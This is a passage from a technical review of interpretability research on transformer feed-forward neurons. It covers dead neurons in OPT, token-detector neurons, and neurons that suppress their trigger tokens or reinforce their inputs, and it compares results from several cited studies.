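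The researchers then tried to prevent these deaths. In one run, they moved the input weights of dead neurons a tenth of the way towards fresh random values after every step. This almost eliminated dead neurons, while the model still used 29 neurons per token. The loss was 2.298, no better than before, and accuracy rose slightly to 46.6%. So the silent neurons could be made active, but this hardly improved the model's predictions, as one would expect if the neurons were surplus and training had left them stuck inactive.

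In another run, they trained for 5,000 steps without the penalty, then increased it gradually over the next 5,000. This also prevented nearly all neuron deaths, but the model ended with 108 active neurons per token, even though the final penalty coefficient was much higher. Apparently, a network that had already learned some features kept more of its neurons active.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) used a stricter limit. Each feed-forward layer kept the K largest neuron values and set the rest to zero. The paper's 35 models each had five layers and a stream of width 256, and were trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Their feed-forward layers ranged from 1 to 64 times as wide as the stream, and K was 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited.

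The researchers describe the share of dead neurons as negligible in layers up to 32 times as wide as the residual stream, where it was 3.5% with K = 8. At 64 times the width, it reached 15.7% with K = 16 and 22.9% with K = 8. OPT's layers are only four times as wide as its residual stream, yet in some of them more than 70% of neurons are dead.

Restarts probably explain much of this difference. Every 1,000 steps, Korznikov and colleagues gave new random weights to any neuron that was active on fewer than 5 tokens in a million. An unused neuron could restart up to 300 times over the 300,000 steps, whereas one in OPT was initialized only once. Korznikov and colleagues' fitted formula also predicts that doubling the number of neurons lowers the loss by about 2.6%, even on text as simple as children's stories. An early layer in OPT might likewise have used more of its neurons if training had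 restarted the silent ones.

The studies also define "dead" differently. For those that count a neuron as dead if it is silent on a sample, the last column of this table uses the 3/N rule.

| Study | A neuron counts as dead if it is | Highest activation frequency consistent with that |
|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | silent on 20 million tokens | 1 token in 6.7 million |
| Korznikov and colleagues | active on fewer than 1 validation token in a million | 1 in 1 million |
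| Cetin and colleagues | silent for one training step (1,048,576 tokens) | 1 in 350,000 |
| Wild and Anderson | silent on one batch (8,192 tokens) | 1 in 2,700 |
| Ren and Liu | silent on every possible input | never active |

Some of the inactive neurons in Cetin and colleagues' models would probably be alive by OPT's definition, so their 30% is an upper estimate. A neuron for a phrase that occurs once in two million tokens would also be alive by that definition, but Korznikov and colleagues would count it as dead, and their training procedure would probably have overwritten it.

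### Why the first half of the network

Of the three explanations, the concept-to-neuron argument best accounts for the concentration of dead neurons in the first half of OPT, because it is the only one that directly predicts more spare neurons in early layers. In the general theory, dying ReLU units are more common in deeper layers. Normalization is placed the same way in every block of a model, so its placement alone can't explain why the first half differs from the second.

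However, this argument works only in combination with stranding. A shortage of useful patterns explains why many early neurons have little to contribute, but a neuron that falls silent tends to stay silent because its gradient is zero. Judging by the 350M model, architecture may determine whether this happens at all.

This argument is a judgement from indirect evidence, some of which counts against it. The narrowing experiment is the hardest to reconcile, since a layer with fewer neurons should have fewer unused ones. Perhaps only some neurons start with random weights close enough to a useful pattern to learn it, so a layer leaves a similar fraction unused at any width. But in OPT the dead fraction grows with the size of the model. Depth and training settings vary along with width there, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

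A more direct test would be to restart dead neurons in an OPT-style model and record the results for each layer. If early layers have run out of useful patterns to detect, the restarted neurons should fall silent again or duplicate other neurons, and the loss should hardly change. If the neurons are only stuck, they should learn useful patterns and the loss should fall. Cetin and colleagues' restarts left the loss unchanged, which favours the first explanation. But they report dead neurons as an average over all layers, and their penalty on activity may itself have made the extra neurons useless.

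## Neurons that detect single tokens

The argument that early layers have more neurons than patterns depends on some neurons responding to one pattern each. The simplest such pattern is a single token. Voita and colleagues searched the first half of each OPT model for token detectors, neurons that are almost always active when the input is one of a few tokens and almost never otherwise, whatever the preceding text.

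### The test for a token detector

A token detector's activations must come almost entirely from its tokens, and those tokens must almost always activate it. A neuron that is active on every word meets only the second condition, while a neuron that responds to "title" only in film reviews may meet only the first.

The researchers checked both conditions on over 5 million tokens, with a threshold of 95% at each step:

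1. For each neuron, count how many different tokens it takes to account for at least 95% of its activations. Keep the neuron if the number is between one and five.
2. Call a token covered if the neuron is active on at least 95% of the token's occurrences.
3. Add up the neuron's activations on all its covered tokens. The neuron is a detector if they make up at least 95% of its activations.

These counts exclude the begin-of-sentence token, which marks the start of every text. Nothing comes before this token, so the residual stream at its position is identical in every text, and a neuron is active there either always or never. In a sample of about 2,440 texts of 2,048 tokens, a neuron that is active on every begin-of-sentence token and on 100 unrelated words would have 96% of its activations on that token. If the counts included it, the neuron would pass all three steps without distinguishing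 any word from any other.

Such false detectors would probably have been common, because so many OPT neurons are active mostly on the marker. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting weights and found 105 neurons that detect the marker.

### Two made-up neurons

Suppose a neuron is active 1,000 times in the sample, mostly on forms of the word "title". A space inside the quotation marks is part of the token.

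| Token | Occurrences | Neuron active | Share | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " title" | 700 | 690 | 98.6% | yes |
| "Title" | 200 | 196 | 98.0% | yes |
| " titles" | 90 | 88 | 97.8% | yes |
| "title" | 20 | 12 | 60.0% | no |
| All others | about 5 million | 14 | close to 0% | no |

The two most frequent triggers account for 886 of the 1,000 activations, which is not enough for step 1. Adding " titles" brings the total to 974, or 97.4%, so three tokens are enough. The same three are the covered tokens, so the neuron also passes step 3 with 974 activations. It counts as a detector of " title", "Title" and " titles", but not of "title" without a space, although it activates on more than half of that token's occurrences.

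Now suppose a neuron detects the two-word phrase " the title", responding to " title" only after " the". Of the 700 occurrences of " title", 210 follow " the", and the neuron is active on 205 of these and on 5 other tokens. It passes step 1 easily, because " title" accounts for 205 of its 210 activations. But it is active on only 205 of the 700 occurrences of " title", or 29%, so it has no covered tokens and fails.

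The thresholds can greatly affect whether a borderline neuron passes. If the first neuron were active on 660 occurrences of " title" instead of 690, the share would be 94.3% and the token would no longer be covered. The remaining covered tokens would account for only 284 of its 970 activations, so the neuron would clearly fail instead of clearly passing. Voita and colleagues do not report how many neurons would pass at other thresholds.

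Rare tokens create the opposite problem, because the researchers give no minimum number of occurrences. A neuron that is active only three times, on all three occurrences of an unusual surname, passes the test. But a neuron that responds to only 80% of a token's occurrences would be active on all three about half the time. This matters in OPT because the alive neurons in the sparse layers rarely activate. Some neurons that pass may therefore be less reliable detectors than the 95% threshold suggests.

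### How many there are

The 66B model has 5,351 token detectors, and smaller models have fewer. Most of them respond to variants of one word, which differ in capitalization, in grammatical form or in whether a space comes first. The examples that Voita and colleagues print include a neuron in layer 1 for four forms of "title" and one in layer 10 for "school", "schools", "schooling" and the fragment "chool". Another neuron in layer 10 responds to eight tokens: forms of "he", "him" and "himself". (The limit of five applies only to the tokens needed to reach 95% of a neuron's activations, so a detector can also cover rarer ones.)

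The tokenizer treats these variants as unrelated entries, and a detector gives later layers one signal for all of them. The pronoun's group includes words with quite different spellings.

| 66B model | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors among all neurons | 5,351 | 2,359,296 | 0.23% |
| Detectors among neurons in the first half | 5,351 | 1,179,648 | 0.45% |
| Tokens with a detector in any single layer | at most about 1,500 | 50,272 | at most 3% |
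| Tokens with a detector in some layer | over 10,000 | 50,272 | about 20% |

Dead neurons make up a large part of the first half of the network, so detectors are a larger share of the alive neurons than of all neurons. But even if 70% of the neurons in each of those 32 layers were dead, detectors would be only 1.5% of the rest. Voita and colleagues write that many of the alive neurons are reserved for tokens and n-grams. Single-token detectors are numerous, but they make up a small proportion of the alive neurons, at least with thresholds this strict.

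The first half of the network has more than enough neurons to give every token its own detector, yet about four in five tokens have none. This fits the view that many neurons are silent because only some patterns are useful enough to have a dedicated neuron. Part of the gap comes from the measurement, since a token counts as covered only if it appears in the 5 million.

A few hundred common tokens make up much of any document, so detectors that cover a fifth of the vocabulary may be active on a larger share of the text if they mostly detect common words. Voita and colleagues do not report this share.

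### Where they are in the network

In the smaller OPT models, the number of detectors per layer rises with depth and then falls. Models of 13B parameters and larger have many detectors in the first layer, and the number then changes in three stages, rising or falling steadily within each. Voita and colleagues interpret this as a qualitative difference, and suggest that larger models perform more complicated reasoning with more distinct stages.

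The change in shape is weak evidence about reasoning, because the curve counts only neurons that detect words. Layer size and batch size don't explain the change well either. The first layer of the 13B model has 20,480 neurons, only 25% more than that of the 6.7B model, which follows the other pattern. Zhang and colleagues report that the 13B and 30B models were trained with batches twice as large as the 6.7B model's, but that the 66B model used the same batch size as the 6.7B model. The 66B model still follows the same pattern as the 13B and 30B models.

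The small models are arguably the stranger case, because more of their detectors are in later layers. It is unclear why, since recognising a token should be easiest in the first layer, before other blocks have added to the residual stream.

### What a detector adds to the embedding

The embedding already identifies the current token, and any later layer can read it from the residual stream, so it is not obvious why a model would use a neuron to detect a single token such as "title".

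The puzzle gets harder when one looks at what the neuron adds. Write e(t) for the embedding of token t, u for a detector's output weights and h for its value when the input is t. If h were the same every time, the detector would change the stream from

e(t) to e(t) + h·u

This is a fixed vector for each token, so training could have put it into e(t) without using a neuron. In practice, h varies with the context, and a record of whether the neuron is on or off can't show by how much.

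Neurons that respond to single words are common in GPT-2, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest an explanation. They found many near-duplicate neurons that respond to the same word but treat its variants differently, depending on whether the token is a whole word, the beginning of one or the middle. They infer from this that embeddings may not contain all the relevant information about a token, and that the model uses neurons to create an "extended" embedding of higher capacity. They did not test this interpretation.

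The capacity explanation does not fit OPT well if capacity means room to store facts about each token. Larger models have wider embeddings, with 9,216 parameters per token in the 66B model, so they should need less extra room, yet they have more detectors. The 350M model has narrow embeddings and should need the extra room most, but it has no neurons specialised for a few tokens.

A more plausible version is that OPT's sharing of input and output embeddings, known as weight tying, gives each vector the conflicting roles of representing the current token and scoring the next one. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) examines which role influences the vectors more. It compares two training runs of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, one with shared vectors and one with separate input and output vectors. After a linear transformation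 to align the sets, the shared vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the separate output vectors and 0.525 with the separate input vectors. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) A comparison of two larger models gave 0.637 and 0.507.

The researchers trace this to early training, when the gradients from the output side are much larger. The bias shrank when they scaled up the gradients from the input side. They also trained a translator for each layer to turn the stream at that depth into next-token predictions, and measured how far these were from the model's final predictions. At the input, the distance was about 9.2 bits with shared vectors and 7.0 bits with separate ones, and the gap narrowed over the following layers. The two OLMo runs used different versions of the training data, which could explain some of the difference.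 They did not test OPT, but if its embeddings have the same bias, its early layers start from vectors better suited to scoring predictions than to representing the input, and detectors could supply the missing information about the input.

Weight tying also limits what the embeddings can do alone. If no layer added anything to the stream, and leaving normalization aside, the score of token s after token t would be e(t)·e(s), which is also the score of t after s. "Weather" would promote "patterns" exactly as much as "patterns" promoted "weather", whatever the embeddings. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) shows that a model with tied embeddings and no layers cannot perfectly model pairs of tokens. A detector can activate on "weather" and promote "patterns" without doing the reverse, because its input and output weights are separate.

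There is some direct evidence that early feed-forward layers rewrite the token's representation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied GPT-2 Small, which also ties its embeddings. The researchers subtracted the embedding from the residual stream after the first feed-forward layer had read it. On the first 1,024 tokens of 3,000 web documents, the average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. The first block's output apparently contained everything that later layers needed from the embedding. The researchers therefore use the first feed-forward layer's response to a token on its own as the token's "effective embedding".

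This result is suggestive, but it concerns the whole layer, not only its detectors. The average may also combine two opposing effects. In a tied model, the raw embedding tends to raise the current token's score as the next word, which is usually a wrong prediction. Removing the embedding could improve the final predictions but make the token harder for later layers to read, with little net change in the loss.

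The 350M model fits the explanation based on tying. Its separate conversion matrices let its input and output vectors differ, so it would have less need for detectors. But its different normalization could explain the result instead, as it could the missing dead neurons. It would be cleaner to train the same small model with and without tying and count the detectors in each.

Even if correct, an account of this kind would not explain why the 66B model has detectors at many depths, for example for "title" in layer 1 and "school" in layer 10. If detectors only completed the embeddings, the best place for them would be the first layer, where every later layer could use the result.

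### Whether the layers form an ensemble

No layer of the 66B model covers more than about 1,500 tokens, so the total of over 10,000 must come from at least seven layers. Voita and colleagues found that the tokens covered in each layer mostly differ from those covered in the layers below. They call this ensemble-like, as opposed to sequential, and describe it as a "divide-and-conquer" strategy that lets larger models cover many tokens.

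In statistics, the members of an ensemble all estimate the same quantity, and averaging them cancels some of their errors. Gurnee and colleagues use the word in this sense when they suggest, as one possible reason for near-duplicate neurons, that several neurons may compute the same feature with independent errors. Token detectors in different layers are nearly the opposite of such an ensemble, because they respond to different tokens. Losing one of several duplicates should do little damage, while losing the only detector for a token could remove that detector's contribution entirely.

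The new coverage expected by chance is also hard to estimate, and Voita and colleagues make no comparison with it. If each layer detected 1,500 tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, ten layers would cover about 13,100 tokens, and 74% of the tokens detected in the eleventh layer would still be new. A layer that detected mostly new tokens would then need no special explanation. But if detectors formed only for the 15,000 most common tokens, ten random layers would cover about 9,800 of them, and only 35% of the tokens detected in the eleventh layer would be new. A much higher share would then mean that something keeps layers from detecting the same tokens.

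If layers do avoid repetition, a sequential process could produce the same pattern. Once a detector in layer 2 adds its vector for "title" to the residual stream, every later layer can use it. A second detector for "title" in layer 6 would improve predictions less, so training would be less likely to produce one. The tokens detected in layer 6 would then differ from those in layer 2 because layer 6 builds on layer 2's output.

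Voita and colleagues take the idea of an ensemble from work on image recognition. In 2016, Andreas Veit and colleagues found that deleting a single layer from a residual network, whose layers add to a running total as in a transformer, does little harm. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeats the experiment on transformers. Deleting the first layer did serious damage, but deleting any other layer made predictions only very slightly worse.

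Voita and colleagues also cite two earlier transformer studies that dropped or reordered layers. One of them, by Angela Fan and colleagues (2020), is weak support for a claim about OPT because its method drops layers at random during training, which prepares the model to work without them. The 66B OPT model's configuration file from Hugging Face sets this layer dropping to zero.

A model may be able to do without a layer even if its layers aren't interchangeable. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) tested both properties in Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, and BERT-Large, a 24-layer model from Google. Skipping a few middle layers did not cause catastrophic failure, but replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer did, and it was the most damaging change the researchers tried. If the middle layers all did the same job, using copies of one should have worked at least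 as well as skipping them.

*No Free Swap* (2026) swaps pairs of layers in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium and uses KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions are identical, to measure how much they change. The divergence was below 0.10 for most pairs between the fourth and thirteenth layers, but above 2.0 for every pair that included the first or last layer. The first three layers formed a separate block. One would expect most of the processing of single tokens in these three layers, and Gurnee and colleagues did find GPT-2's single-word neurons mainly in the first two. So in this model, the layers with the most word detectors are among the hardest to exchange.

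Swapping or deleting a whole block also changes its attention layer, so none of these experiments isolates the detectors. They also measure average performance, which would hardly change if a layer's detectors covered only a small part of the text. One could instead switch off only the detectors in one layer of OPT and measure the loss at the positions where their trigger tokens occur. If the layers divide the vocabulary between them, the loss should rise at those positions and stay about the same elsewhere. If other layers can compensate, it should hardly rise.

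## What token detectors write back: next-token candidates up, the current token down

Voita and colleagues projected the output weights of token detectors onto the vocabulary to see what these neurons write to the residual stream. The tokens with the highest scores were likely next tokens, as in earlier studies of feed-forward neurons. The tokens with the lowest scores were often the ones that activate the neuron. For example, the detector for "weather" raises the score of "patterns" and lowers the score of "weather".

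*Neurons in Large Language Models: Dead, N-gram, Positional* concludes that early layers actively remove the identity of the current token from the residual stream. The evidence is mainly the signs of projections, which could have other explanations.

### Both ends of the list

Voita and colleagues print both ends of the list for four detectors in the 66B model. The table shows three of them.

| Detector | Raises most | Lowers most |
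|---|---|---|
| "title" (layer 1) | "holder" 0.08, "holders" 0.07, "Shot" 0.07, "sponsor" 0.06 | four forms of "title", −0.06 to −0.09; "category" −0.06 |
| "weather" (layer 5) | "patterns" 0.11, "conditions" 0.10, "pattern" 0.10, "condition" 0.08, "proof" 0.07 | "antry" −0.08, "bart" −0.08; three forms of "weather", −0.07 |
| "school" (layer 10) | "girl" 0.10, "boy" 0.09, "House" 0.09, "district" 0.09 | forms of "school", −0.12 to −0.15 |

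The tokens that each neuron promotes most are plausible continuations, as in "titleholder", "weatherproof" and "school district". Each neuron promotes the same tokens in every context, and only the strength varies. For example, all four tokens that the "title" neuron promotes suit a sporting title, but the neuron is active on nearly every occurrence of the word, including titles of books and films.

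The tokens a detector lowers most are not always its triggers. The two lowest tokens for the "weather" neuron are word fragments unrelated to weather. The fourth detector responds to "he", "him" and "himself", but the four tokens it lowers most (−0.14 to −0.17) are forms of "his", which is not one of its triggers.

Four chosen examples are weak evidence, and the count over all detectors is more informative. If a detector's output weights were unrelated to its triggers, each trigger would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being among the five lowest of the 50,272 tokens. With 5,351 detectors and about four triggers each, about two detectors would have a trigger in the bottom five by chance.

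### Is 80% more than chance?

Over 80% of token detectors have output weights that point away from their triggers, although the triggers are not always the tokens the neurons suppress most. Voita and colleagues give no baseline for this figure. A random direction would have a negative projection on a given token about half the time, so the figure should be compared with roughly 50%.

Sampling error can't explain the gap. If each of the 66B model's 5,351 detectors had a random sign, the share of negative ones would almost always be between 48% and 52%. But some of the detectors in the 80% would have had a negative sign anyway. Suppose that a share f of them write against their triggers systematically and the rest have random signs. Then

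f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.8, which gives f = 0.6

On this reading, about 60% of detectors suppress their triggers for a reason, and a further 20% do so by accident.

The 50% baseline could be wrong. If the embeddings share a component, a neuron whose output weights point slightly against it has a negative projection on almost every token, including its triggers. But lowering every score by the same amount suppresses nothing, because softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between them. A detector with a projection of −0.03 on "title" and an average of −0.05 over the vocabulary makes "title" more likely relative to a typical token.

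Two corrections would deal with this, and both need only the weights and the list of detectors. The first is to subtract each neuron's average projection before taking the sign. The second is to shuffle triggers at random among detectors in the same layer and count how often the projections are still negative. If the share stayed near 80% after shuffling, the original result would not be evidence of an effect specific to triggers. The examples make that unlikely, since "school" neurons suppress "school" in particular, but they are the clearest cases and may not be typical.

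### Buried or removed

Voita and colleagues distinguish two ways the current token could fade as the residual stream turns into a prediction of the next one. On the older view, layers add more and more information about the next token, so the original vector becomes a small part of the total. On their view, some updates also subtract information about the current token.

Suppose that the current token's vector is (1, 0, 0) and the following layers add (0, 3, 0), so the stream becomes (1, 3, 0). Because layers read a normalized copy of the stream, the first entry they read drops from 1 to about 0.32, but a later neuron can still recover the token with larger input weights. If the layers add (−1, 3, 0) instead, the stream becomes (0, 3, 0), and no weight on the first entry can recover the token.

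The first feed-forward layer appears to move the stream from the current token towards the next. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) looked for small sets of parameters that reproduce a model's next-token predictions from the current token alone. The largest share of these parameters was in the first feed-forward layer, even in a randomly initialized model. In GPT-2 Large and Pythia-160M, this layer turned the stream noticeably towards representations of the next token. Voita and colleagues attribute the same effect to the updates from token detectors. Both toy cases involve such a turn, though, so the result doesn't show whether the layer buries the current token or subtracts it.

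The extent of any subtraction depends on the neuron's value. If the token's embedding is e, the neuron's output weights are u and its value is h, adding h·u changes the dot product of the stream with e from |e|² to

|e|² + h·(u·e)

If e has length 1 and u·e is −0.09, as for one form of "title", an activation of 1 removes 9% of the token's component, and removing all of it takes an activation of about 11. The study recorded only whether each neuron was active, so its data can't show whether detectors remove most of the embedding or only a small part.

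Even complete subtraction would not by itself remove the token's identity from the stream. A detector for "weather" that cancelled the embedding would leave behind its own vector, which promotes "patterns" and "conditions". If no other token leaves quite the same vector, a later layer could still identify the input as "weather". The detector clears only the direction in which the embedding stored the word. Some detail, such as whether the word had a capital letter, could be lost, but only if the detector made the variants indistinguishable.

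### Erasing a word or preventing its repetition

OPT uses the same embeddings for input and output, so a detector that reduces the "title" component of the residual stream also lowers the score of "title" as the next word. Either effect could be the detector's purpose.

Lowering the current token's score is useful because, when the input and output embeddings are shared, a token's embedding tends to promote that same token as the next word, and English rarely repeats a word immediately. A detector that fires on "title" and lowers the score of "title" counters this tendency directly. On this reading, the neuron fits the key-value account of feed-forward neurons, except that it also suppresses a continuation.

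The "he" and "him" detector fits the prediction reading fairly well. "He his" and "him his" are unlikely sequences, so lowering "his" helps to predict the next word, whereas a neuron that erased the input "he" should lower "he" most. The evidence isn't decisive, because the pronouns probably have similar embeddings, and a longer embedding gives a larger projection even when its direction fits less well. Lopardo and colleagues found that shared embeddings resemble separate output vectors more than separate input vectors, which also favours the prediction reading if it holds for OPT.

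Digits, certain punctuation marks and words such as "very" often follow themselves, so their detectors could help separate the two explanations. These detectors should suppress their triggers less, or not at all, if the purpose is to prevent repetition, but as much as other detectors do if the purpose is to erase the input. One could test this by comparing each detector's projections with how often its triggers repeat in a large text.

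A model with separate input and output embeddings would allow a more direct test, since each neuron could be projected onto the input and output vectors separately. The 350M OPT model comes closest, but it has no neurons specialised for a few tokens.

### What an ablation would show

Projections show what a neuron writes but not how the model uses it. The usual causal test is ablation, in which researchers delete a component's contribution and measure what changes. For a detector, this means setting its value to zero wherever its triggers occur. If detectors remove the current token, ablating them should leave more of its embedding in later layers and make the model more likely to repeat it.

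That experiment would delete the promotion of next tokens along with the suppression. A finer version would take only the part of the output weights that lies along the trigger's embedding out of the neuron's output:

u′ = u − (u·e / |e|²)·e

For neuron 1 of the toy layer, with output weights (−0.5, 0, 1) and "weather" at (1, 0, 0), this gives (0, 0, 1). The neuron still promotes "patterns" just as strongly but no longer suppresses "weather". An experimenter could then apply the change only to what later layers read, or only to what reaches the final prediction. The first change should hurt the model's predictions if the suppression serves to clear the stream for later layers, and the second should if it serves to prevent repetition.

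*Copy Suppression* ran a related test on an attention head near the end of GPT-2 Small that lowers the scores of words the model is about to copy from earlier in the text. The researchers kept only the part of the head's output that points against the output embedding of the word it attends to, and only for the words the model already predicted most strongly. They replaced the rest with an average and measured how much of the model's performance remained. The same test would suit token detectors, with the trigger in place of the attended word.

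No one seems to have published an ablation of OPT's detectors. The closest causal evidence for removal concerns attention heads in gelu-4l, a much smaller model with four layers. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution memory*, a post from a 2023 research training programme, describes a vector that one first-layer head writes to the residual stream. Nearly all of the vector remained through the second layer, but almost none after the attention heads of the third, consistently across 300 prompts. Six of those third-layer heads wrote in the opposite direction and together cancelled about 90% of the vector.

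The researchers then subtracted the first head's output from the content that the third-layer heads copy, but left it in place for the rest of the model. Most of the clean-up disappeared. The third-layer heads were therefore responding to what the first head had written, not writing in the opposite direction by coincidence. The OPT evidence lacks this step. The experiment shows that removal occurs in a transformer, although the erased vector came from another attention head and not from the token embedding.

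The same experiment also shows that vocabulary projection can mislead. The researchers applied the final normalization and the output embeddings to the first head's output, a method closely related to projecting a neuron's output weights. On four prompts chosen for the purpose, the head seemed to push the model towards the right word. One prompt was about a cupboard and ended "either on the top or on the", where the model predicted "bottom". Yet the result stayed the same when the head received unrelated text as its input, so the head could not have been working out the answer. The cleaning heads also cancelled most of its apparent contribution later. Across about 30,000 positions, its effect on the scores had a correlation of −0.72 with the part of the cleaning heads' effect that depended on it.

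In the 66B model, later layers may likewise undo the "title" detector's promotion of "sponsor" or its suppression of "title", and this would not be visible in the detector's own weights.

### Earlier signs of deletion

Voita and colleagues describe their result as, to the best of their knowledge, the first example of mechanisms specialised in removing information from the residual stream. The idea had appeared almost two years earlier in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, where Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) reported "hints" that some neurons and attention heads clear parts of the stream by reading information and writing its negative. They noted that some feed-forward neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, which may indicate deletion. They added that such neurons might delete only under certain conditions, which fits a token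 detector that suppresses its trigger.

They gave no count and no example of a particular neuron, and did not test what the deletion was for. The OPT study links the negative writing to identifiable tokens in thousands of neurons and gives examples. Earlier work had already suggested that models delete, but this is the first detailed account of this kind for feed-forward neurons.

Elhage and colleagues also suggested that deleting used information would make room in the stream. Information there persists until some layer removes it, and the stream has far fewer dimensions than the network has neurons writing to it. Halfway through the 66B OPT model, 32 layers with four neurons per dimension have had a chance to write, a total of 128 neurons for every dimension.

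This reason applies only weakly to token embeddings. The same researchers found that in large models the embeddings occupy a relatively small fraction of the stream's dimensions, so erasing them frees little space. But anything left in the dimensions that the output embeddings read affects the prediction directly, which again makes it likely that detectors suppress their triggers for the sake of predictions.

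### Comparing input and output weights

Elhage and colleagues' remark suggests a test that needs no text. The cosine similarity of a neuron's input weights w and output weights u is

cos(w, u) = (w·u) / (|w|·|u|)

The cosine between a neuron's input weights w and output weights u runs from −1 to 1. A neuron with a positive cosine adds more of the direction it detects, and one with a negative cosine removes some of it. If we ignore normalization and assume the bias is zero, an active neuron's value is w·x, and adding (w·x)u to the stream changes w·x to (w·x)(1 + w·u). If w·u is −1, the neuron erases what it detected, and if w·u is −0.5, half remains.

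In the toy layer, neuron 3 has identical input and output weights, so their cosine is 1. The cosine is −0.32 for neuron 1, which lowers "weather", and −0.65 for neuron 2.

Gurnee and colleagues computed this cosine for GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-160M and compared it with how often each neuron is active. Nearly all the neurons that were active very often had almost opposite input and output weights, and most of them were in the first quarter of the network. The cosines rarely went beyond about ±0.8. At −0.8, 64% of the squared length of the output weights points directly opposite to the input weights, and the remaining 36% is perpendicular to them.

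This agrees with the OPT result on where removal happens, but these neurons are active on most text, while token detectors are inactive on almost all of it. A neuron that is nearly always active behaves almost like a fixed linear step that removes a share of one direction from the residual stream, whatever the word. This resembles the general clearing of memory that Elhage and colleagues suggested. Gurnee and colleagues list the pattern among results they do not fully understand. They also found that these neurons tend not to reappear when the model is trained from different starting weights, which makes a specific function for each one less likely.

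### The reverse order in gated models

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) found a different pattern in 12 recent models with gated neurons, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo. In all of them, the median cosine similarity between a neuron's input and output weights is positive in the early-middle layers, where most neurons reinforce what they detect, and negative in the last layers, where most remove it.

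A gated neuron has two sets of reading weights, so one cosine is not enough to classify it. Its value is

Swish(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x)

where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs. The gate decides whether the neuron acts, and the second factor sets the strength and the sign. Unlike a ReLU neuron, a gated neuron can therefore subtract its output weights as well as add them. Gerstner and Schütze compare the output weights with both sets of reading weights and treat a cosine as clearly different from zero when it exceeds 0.5 in size. The sign of the gate's cosine doesn't matter, because reversing both w_in and the output weights leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. The resulting six classes are spread as follows in OLMo-7B.

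| Class | Cosine of w_in and output | Cosine of gate and output (size) | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 260 | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 847 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | between | above 0.5 | 23,942 | 6.8% |
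| Orthogonal output | between | below 0.5 | 192,377 | 54.6% |

In the conditional classes, the gate reads something different from what the neuron changes. A conditional enrichment neuron might strengthen "review" in the stream, but only when the context calls for a verb. In this model, neurons that reinforce their input outnumber those that deplete it by about nine to one. In the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B, up to half of the neurons in layers 7 to 11 write to a direction they also read, and most of these are conditional enrichment neurons. A distinct group of depletion neurons appears only in the last few layers.

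Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early neurons add related information about a concept, such as "Dublin" when they detect "Ireland", and that the late ones remove attributes no longer needed for the prediction. They planned ablation experiments to test this but had not run them.

Some of their examples look like OPT's token detectors, except that they strengthen the current token instead of suppressing it. A neuron in layer 4 of OLMo-7B activates on "Egypt" and promotes "ian" as the next token, as in "Egyptian". It is a conditional enrichment neuron, and "Egypt" is prominent in all three of its weight vectors when they are projected onto the input embeddings. OLMo-7B has separate input and output embeddings, so this neuron can strengthen the current token while promoting a different next one. In OPT, which uses the same embeddings for both, strengthening "Egypt" would also raise its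 score as the next token. The researchers found this neuron unsystematically, and a single example is little evidence of how common the type is.

### Why the two results can both be true

Gerstner and Schütze present their finding as a reason to doubt that the OPT and GPT-2 results hold for gated models. They also note that OPT's detectors "may or may not be" depletion neurons by their measure, and there are good reasons to expect that many are not.

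A detector only has to separate its triggers from other tokens. Its input weights need some component along the trigger's embedding, but not a large one. At the 66B model's width of 9,216, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in size, so a cosine of 0.3 with "title" already makes the token stand out. Suppose that the output weights have a cosine of −0.3 with "title", and that the rest of the input weights and the rest of the output weights are unrelated. The cosine between the two sets of weights is then

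0.3 × (−0.3) = −0.09

Gerstner and Schütze's method would class such a neuron as one whose output is unrelated to its input, although it detects "title" and suppresses it. Promoting next tokens makes a strongly negative cosine between the input and output weights even less likely, because the part of the output weights that raises "holder" and "sponsor" is unrelated to the part that detects "title".

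One study also reports the median cosine for a whole layer, while the other describes token detectors, which make up only 0.45% of the neurons in the first half of the 66B model. A gated model in which most early neurons reinforce their input could still have the same proportion that suppress their own triggers, because so few neurons would hardly change the median.

The disagreement could still reflect a real difference between architectures, since GPT-2 has many early depletion neurons by the weight-based measure. But the models differ in more than their activation function, such as in their training data and, in some cases, in whether they share embeddings. Computing the cosines of the 5,351 detectors would show how many are depletion neurons. OPT's weights are public, and Gerstner and Schütze's main computation takes less than a minute per model.

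### Late neurons that lower the next token

Neurons near the end of the network also suppress tokens, but they target sets of related tokens instead of the current token. In GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues projected every neuron's output weights onto the vocabulary and looked for neurons that strongly affect a small set of related tokens and barely affect the rest. Neurons that promote such a set become increasingly common from about halfway through the network, but in the final layers the balance shifts suddenly towards neurons that suppress one. One of these suppresses tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and another suppresses years between 1700 and 2050. The pattern was largely the same in five Pythia models, which they included to check that it didn't depend on GPT-2's shared input and output embeddings. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) also found that suppression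 neurons were densest in the final layers of every model it examined.

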